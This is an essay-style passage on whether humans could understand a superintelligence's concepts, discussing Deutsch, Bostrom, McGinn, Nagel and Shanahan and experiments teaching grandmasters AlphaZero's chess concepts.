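People have built instruments that detect neutrinos and quasars and developed theories that explain them, although human senses can detect neither. This answers an objection that David Deutsch considers in an extract from *The Beginning of Infinity*, that there seems to be no reason to expect human brains to understand things human senses cannot detect. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, people could in principle explain everything by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the necessary tools, perhaps including descendants more intelligent than themselves. If those descendants count as tools, the claim is much weaker, because people like us might not understand the explanations.

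Deutsch's main argument is that we could fail to understand a superintelligence's idea only for lack of speed or memory, which computers could supply. If no amount of either would help us, he thinks the world would not be explicable at all, and he considers that view no better than believing in the supernatural. But something could be explicable to one mind and not to another. Deutsch would answer that the human brain is universal, so it could run whatever program the other mind runs.

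For a person to gain understanding this way, the program would have to become part of how they think, as reading does after years of practice. Working through it on paper would not be enough. People can learn a wide range of skills this way, but nobody knows how to load an arbitrary program into a brain, or whether learning could always achieve the same result. The history of science gives Deutsch some support, but it is a biased record, because people do not notice facts they lack the concepts to describe.

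Hall also thinks human intelligence is universal, but he makes a more modest prediction. He imagines taking the ten smartest people a person knows, removing their egos and copying each a hundred times. A thousand such groups, tightly integrated, would make what he calls a "hyperhuman" AI. He believes people could understand any specific thing it did, but would find it harder and harder to keep up with all of it.

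By Hall's figures, such an AI would do the work of a million very bright people. If each wrote a page a day, someone who read 300 pages a day would see 0.03 per cent of the output. Hall points out that everyone is already in a similar position with science as a whole. Most people know that a phone's battery wears out and that coverage has gaps, but know very little about its transistors. They can follow the development of phones in outline but cannot predict it.

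Hall's view is easier to accept than Deutsch's because Hall concedes that people would miss nearly everything. But Hall still assumes that each specific thing could be broken into pieces small enough for a person to understand.

### Animals and missing faculties

Bostrom argues for quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people but do not do science, and an elephant that thought faster or lived in a larger herd would not do it either. Bostrom infers that humans owe their advantage largely to how their brains are organised, and that a better-organised mind might be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals.

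However, brain size is a poor measure of an animal's mental resources. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion nerve cells in an African elephant's brain, roughly three times the human number. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex had only about a third as many as ours. So the elephant may have too few cortical nerve cells, as well as a differently organised brain.

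People also have the advantage of culture. Bostrom replies that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills that no other animal can match. But these bands inherited their language and techniques from many earlier generations, so their skills are the work of many more people than the band's current members.

Bostrom also cites people with *congenital amusia*, who cannot recognise or hum simple tunes, although their hearing and general intelligence may be normal. He concludes that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits, and that there may be other talents for which no human has the circuits. A mind with such a talent might far outperform people even if it had no more computing power than a human brain.

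This is a good reason to think there could be talents no human has, but it is weaker evidence that people could never understand what those talents produced. Someone with amusia can use a pitch meter to see whether a tune has gone up, and can learn the physics of sound and the rules of harmony. They work more slowly and miss the pleasure of the tune, but they can get the facts right. They are helped by notation that musical people invented. If only a superintelligence had a talent, the superintelligence might have to invent the notation for us.

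### The difference between animals and people

How well the comparison with animals works depends on how people differ from them. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference between human minds and those of the higher animals, though great, is one of degree. He thought other animals have at least the beginnings of memory, attention, curiosity and reason.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli replied in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008). They accepted that the human mind evolved, but argued that evolution had produced a break between human minds and those of all other living animals. Many animals can respond to a relation they perceive, such as one object being larger than another. Penn and colleagues thought only people can set aside how things look and reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that two identical cups resemble two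 identical shoes because the items in each pair match.

Some of their evidence came from pigeons. Researchers had trained pigeons to peck one button when a screen showed sixteen identical pictures and another when it showed sixteen different ones. The pigeons could do this with new pictures, which suggests that they understood "same" and "different". But they did much worse when the screen showed only a few pictures. Penn and colleagues thought that the birds were responding to how varied the screen looked. A common measure of variety for *n* different pictures is

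log₂ *n*,

which is 4 for sixteen pictures and 1 for two. Identical pictures score 0, however many there are. Two different pictures are therefore closer to the "same" screens than to the "different" ones, and a bird that judges by variety will often call them the same. A person with the concept would not make this mistake.

In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported a more impressive result with two hooded crows. The crows had been trained only to match identical cards. When shown a card with two matching shapes, they chose another card with two matching shapes, even though the shapes on the two cards were different. This seems to support Darwin, although a crow might also pass by comparing how much the shapes on each card varied.

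We can't infer much from either view about minds above the human level. If Darwin was right, more of the same capacities might produce another large gap. If Penn and colleagues were right, brains have reorganised once and could do so again. But language and reasoning about relations may instead be a threshold that a mind needs to cross only once, with the remaining differences due to speed and memory. Deutsch's position depends on this, and the evidence from animals can't rule it out.

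### Truths people may be unable to grasp

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people have already reached a limit of understanding, because human minds cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He called this kind of limit *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to it, as a monkey's mind is closed to the idea of an electron.

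McGinn thought none of the ways people form concepts would lead them to this property. Introspection reveals experiences but nothing about the brain, and looking at the brain, with or without instruments, reveals only an object in space and its parts. Scientists can infer things they don't observe, but he thought inferences from physical observations would lead only to more physical properties of the same sort. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) quotes him as writing that people are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from the answer. He did not think the answer was supernatural, and a differently built mind might find it easy.

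The claim about inference is the weakest part of the argument. Physicists have inferred that space and time are curved, which is unlike anything people perceive. Scientists studying consciousness also have people's reports about their experiences, so they can look for a theory that explains both those reports and the physical observations.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys fails because a monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness. This is a real difference, but understanding a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. For example, a four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue but may not be able to follow the explanation.

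### Minds that stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel used differences between people to argue that closure is possible. He observed that people with a permanent mental age of nine can understand a great deal but will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He then imagined a whole species like this. If one of its members suspected that some truths were beyond the understanding of their kind, they would be right, even if people like us had never existed to understand those truths. Nagel thought that we could be in the same position.

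Donald Davidson had given an argument in 1974 that seems to rule out the extreme version of this. Someone with entirely different concepts, he reasoned, would have to speak a language that we could not translate at all. To count it as a language, we would have to suppose that its sentences could be true. But we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it, as in

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

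Davidson thought that if we could never translate any of a being's sentences, we would have no reason to call its noises a language or to attribute concepts to it.

Nagel replied that one of his nine-year-olds could use the same argument to wrongly conclude that nothing is beyond their understanding. We could translate the nine-year-olds' language into part of ours, but they could not translate all of ours into theirs.

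Nagel's view is stronger than Davidson's in the case of a superintelligence. Such a system would probably share many concepts with us, particularly if it had learned from human writing, and could discuss the weather in ordinary English. Davidson's argument against a wholly untranslatable language would then not apply, but some of the superintelligence's thoughts could still be beyond us. People might even have good evidence of such thoughts. If the system's medicines worked but nobody could understand how it had designed them, their success would suggest that it had ideas about medicine that we could not follow.

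### What tools and other people add

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that McGinn had confused two kinds of limit. People may be able to state, test and use a theory even if they can't find it intuitive. For example, nobody can picture an electron as quantum mechanics describes it, but physicists can predict its magnetism correctly to more than ten decimal places. McGinn's argument might therefore show only that a correct theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying.

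Vlerick and Boudry also pointed out that people with writing, instruments, computers and colleagues can go beyond the limits of an unaided brain. Nobody could keep the whole atmosphere in mind, for example, but forecasters divide it into millions of boxes and use a computer to calculate how each affects its neighbours. The same equations apply to every box, and forecasters understand them.

This reply works best when a problem divides up this neatly. Nagel's nine-year-olds could find their way home with satellite navigation, which uses corrections from general relativity, and still not understand relativity. Collaboration has a similar weakness. If five people each understand four different parts of a twenty-part theory, the group understands every part, but perhaps nobody understands how the parts fit together. Tools and colleagues clearly extend what people can discover and use, but how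 far they extend what any one person can understand depends on the subject.

### A mind without a self

Shanahan looks for a kind of superior mind that nobody could produce just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Most descriptions of a superior mind only give it more of something, such as speed. Shanahan's candidate is a mind that does not divide the world into a subject, who has experiences, and the objects outside it.

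Shanahan thinks that people make this division because they can distinguish how things seem from how they are. They can then wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they see is an illusion. Descartes was left certain only of his own thinking, which suggests a self cut off from the world. People then struggle with questions such as what consciousness really is, or whether someone would survive uploading. McGinn blames missing concepts for their lack of progress, but Shanahan blames the habit of assuming that these questions have deep answers. A *post-reflective* mind would have thought hard about the questions and lost that habit.

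Evolution gave people a strong attachment to a single, lasting self, and Shanahan thinks this makes the habit of assuming one very hard to break. An AI need not have this attachment. He adapts an idea from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined intelligent creatures that frequently split and merge, much like Nora and her copies. Shanahan adds periods of stability between these events, long enough for connected thought. Such creatures could do science and wonder whether they were deceived, but they might conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, therefore I am".

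This is a more definite proposal than Kant's intuitive understanding, because Shanahan suggests how the mind might come about. It also describes a change in arrangement, like turning a left glove into a right one, so more speed or memory would not produce it. But whether the change is an improvement is unclear. Someone who thinks consciousness poses a real problem will say the post-reflective mind has merely stopped asking about it. Shanahan admits that this state is hard to describe without making it sound trivial, since a young child is also untroubled by metaphysics.

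The proposal is also not specific to superintelligence. Shanahan allows that an AI with only human-level abilities might reach this state, and that a few people may have reached it after decades of mental training. Losing the sense of a separate self would not by itself help anyone prove a theorem. Readers can also follow his description reasonably well, so a mind can differ from ours in kind and still be comprehensible.

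### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Philosophers debate closure, but researchers can also take a system that already outperforms people and try to teach people the concepts it uses. The most direct attempt used AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from it and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

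The researchers represented a concept as a pattern, *v*, in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line it had considered and rejected. If *z*⁺ is its activity for a position in the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity at the same point in the rejected one, they looked for a pattern such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the pattern is present. Many patterns can satisfy this condition, so they looked for one that used as little of the network as possible.

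They then removed the concepts they could not teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know them, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that were no easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games, about a quarter of the rest.

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three stages, usually with four puzzles per concept in each. First they tried to find the best move unaided. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

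| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. AlphaZero had combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The grandmaster who studied this concept described part of another puzzle based on it as "not natural".

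The scores improved for all four players, but the experiment was very small. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises with probability

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

Schut and colleagues calculated the average gain differently and found it statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept.

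The missing control group is a bigger problem. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They describe no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have learned mainly to look for stranger moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier by chance, despite random allocation.

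*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The results support this for some of the concepts that survived the filters. They don't show whether humans could grasp the concepts the researchers discarded, although many of those were probably familiar, or useful in only one position.

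### Lessons outside chess

A larger experiment did have a control group. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of points, collecting a reward or paying a penalty on each move. A cautious player could earn 200 points a move, for a maximum of 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each move earned 400:

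3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The researchers arranged players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. People in later generations saw the average scores of some players from the generation before and chose one to learn from.

Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the strategy. In the groups with machines, people learned it by copying the machines, and nine of the 15 groups kept it in every later generation, after the machines had gone. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in those later generations could also describe the strategy in words, and so had done more than imitate it.

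The strategy is simple to state once found, and people missed it mostly because they dislike losses. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues also tried strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions, but these were too complex for people to learn and pass on. A discovery that is hard for people to make can therefore be easy for them to learn, though some are hard to learn as well.

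Fluent explanations do not always help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people how to choose the most informative examples to learn from. Participants practised on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related subjects. Short explanations by experts helped the participants who had started out strongest. Explanations generated with a language model did not help, although they received higher ratings for quality. A person could easily feel that they understood a superintelligence because it explained itself well, so such ratings cannot replace a test on new cases.

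Language models can also pass on human knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which novice tutors responded to students' mistakes after reading a model's account of what expert tutors know. The experiment is useful evidence about teaching, but it does not test whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has, because the experts already had the knowledge.

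### Concepts with too many parts

The hardest concepts for people to learn might be those with too many parts to consider together. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this limit with charts showing how several factors interacted. For example, how much someone prefers fresh cake to frozen might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on whether the cake has icing. People became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance.

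Paper helps only partly. Five factors with two possible values each have

2⁵ = 32

combinations, and anyone can look up the right one in a table. Twenty factors have more than a million. A person could still look up any single entry, but would not see what the entries had in common, if the pattern depended on all twenty factors at once.

People usually get around such limits by chunking, or treating several pieces of information as one. A driver can think about speed without separately considering distance and time, because speed combines them in a fixed way. Chunking works less well when every detail changes the significance of every other, because a chunk hides details the person still needs. A mind that could hold only four things in view might never grasp a concept made up of such details, even if a mind that could hold twenty found it simple.

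The grandmasters' success provides little evidence about concepts of this kind. They had spent their lives building chunks for chess, and could study each position on a board for as long as they had time. AlphaZero's ideas were also closer to theirs than its training might suggest. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it had developed internal counterparts of many human chess concepts by itself. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught may have combined familiar parts in new ways, with few enough parts for an expert to handle.

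A better test would use machine concepts with known numbers of interacting parts, and give people months to study them using any notes and computers they liked. If their predictions for new cases stopped improving at around four parts, however long they practised, that would be good evidence of a limit on what people can understand. But they might learn to group the parts, as Faloon did with his digits, and make good predictions for concepts with many more than four.
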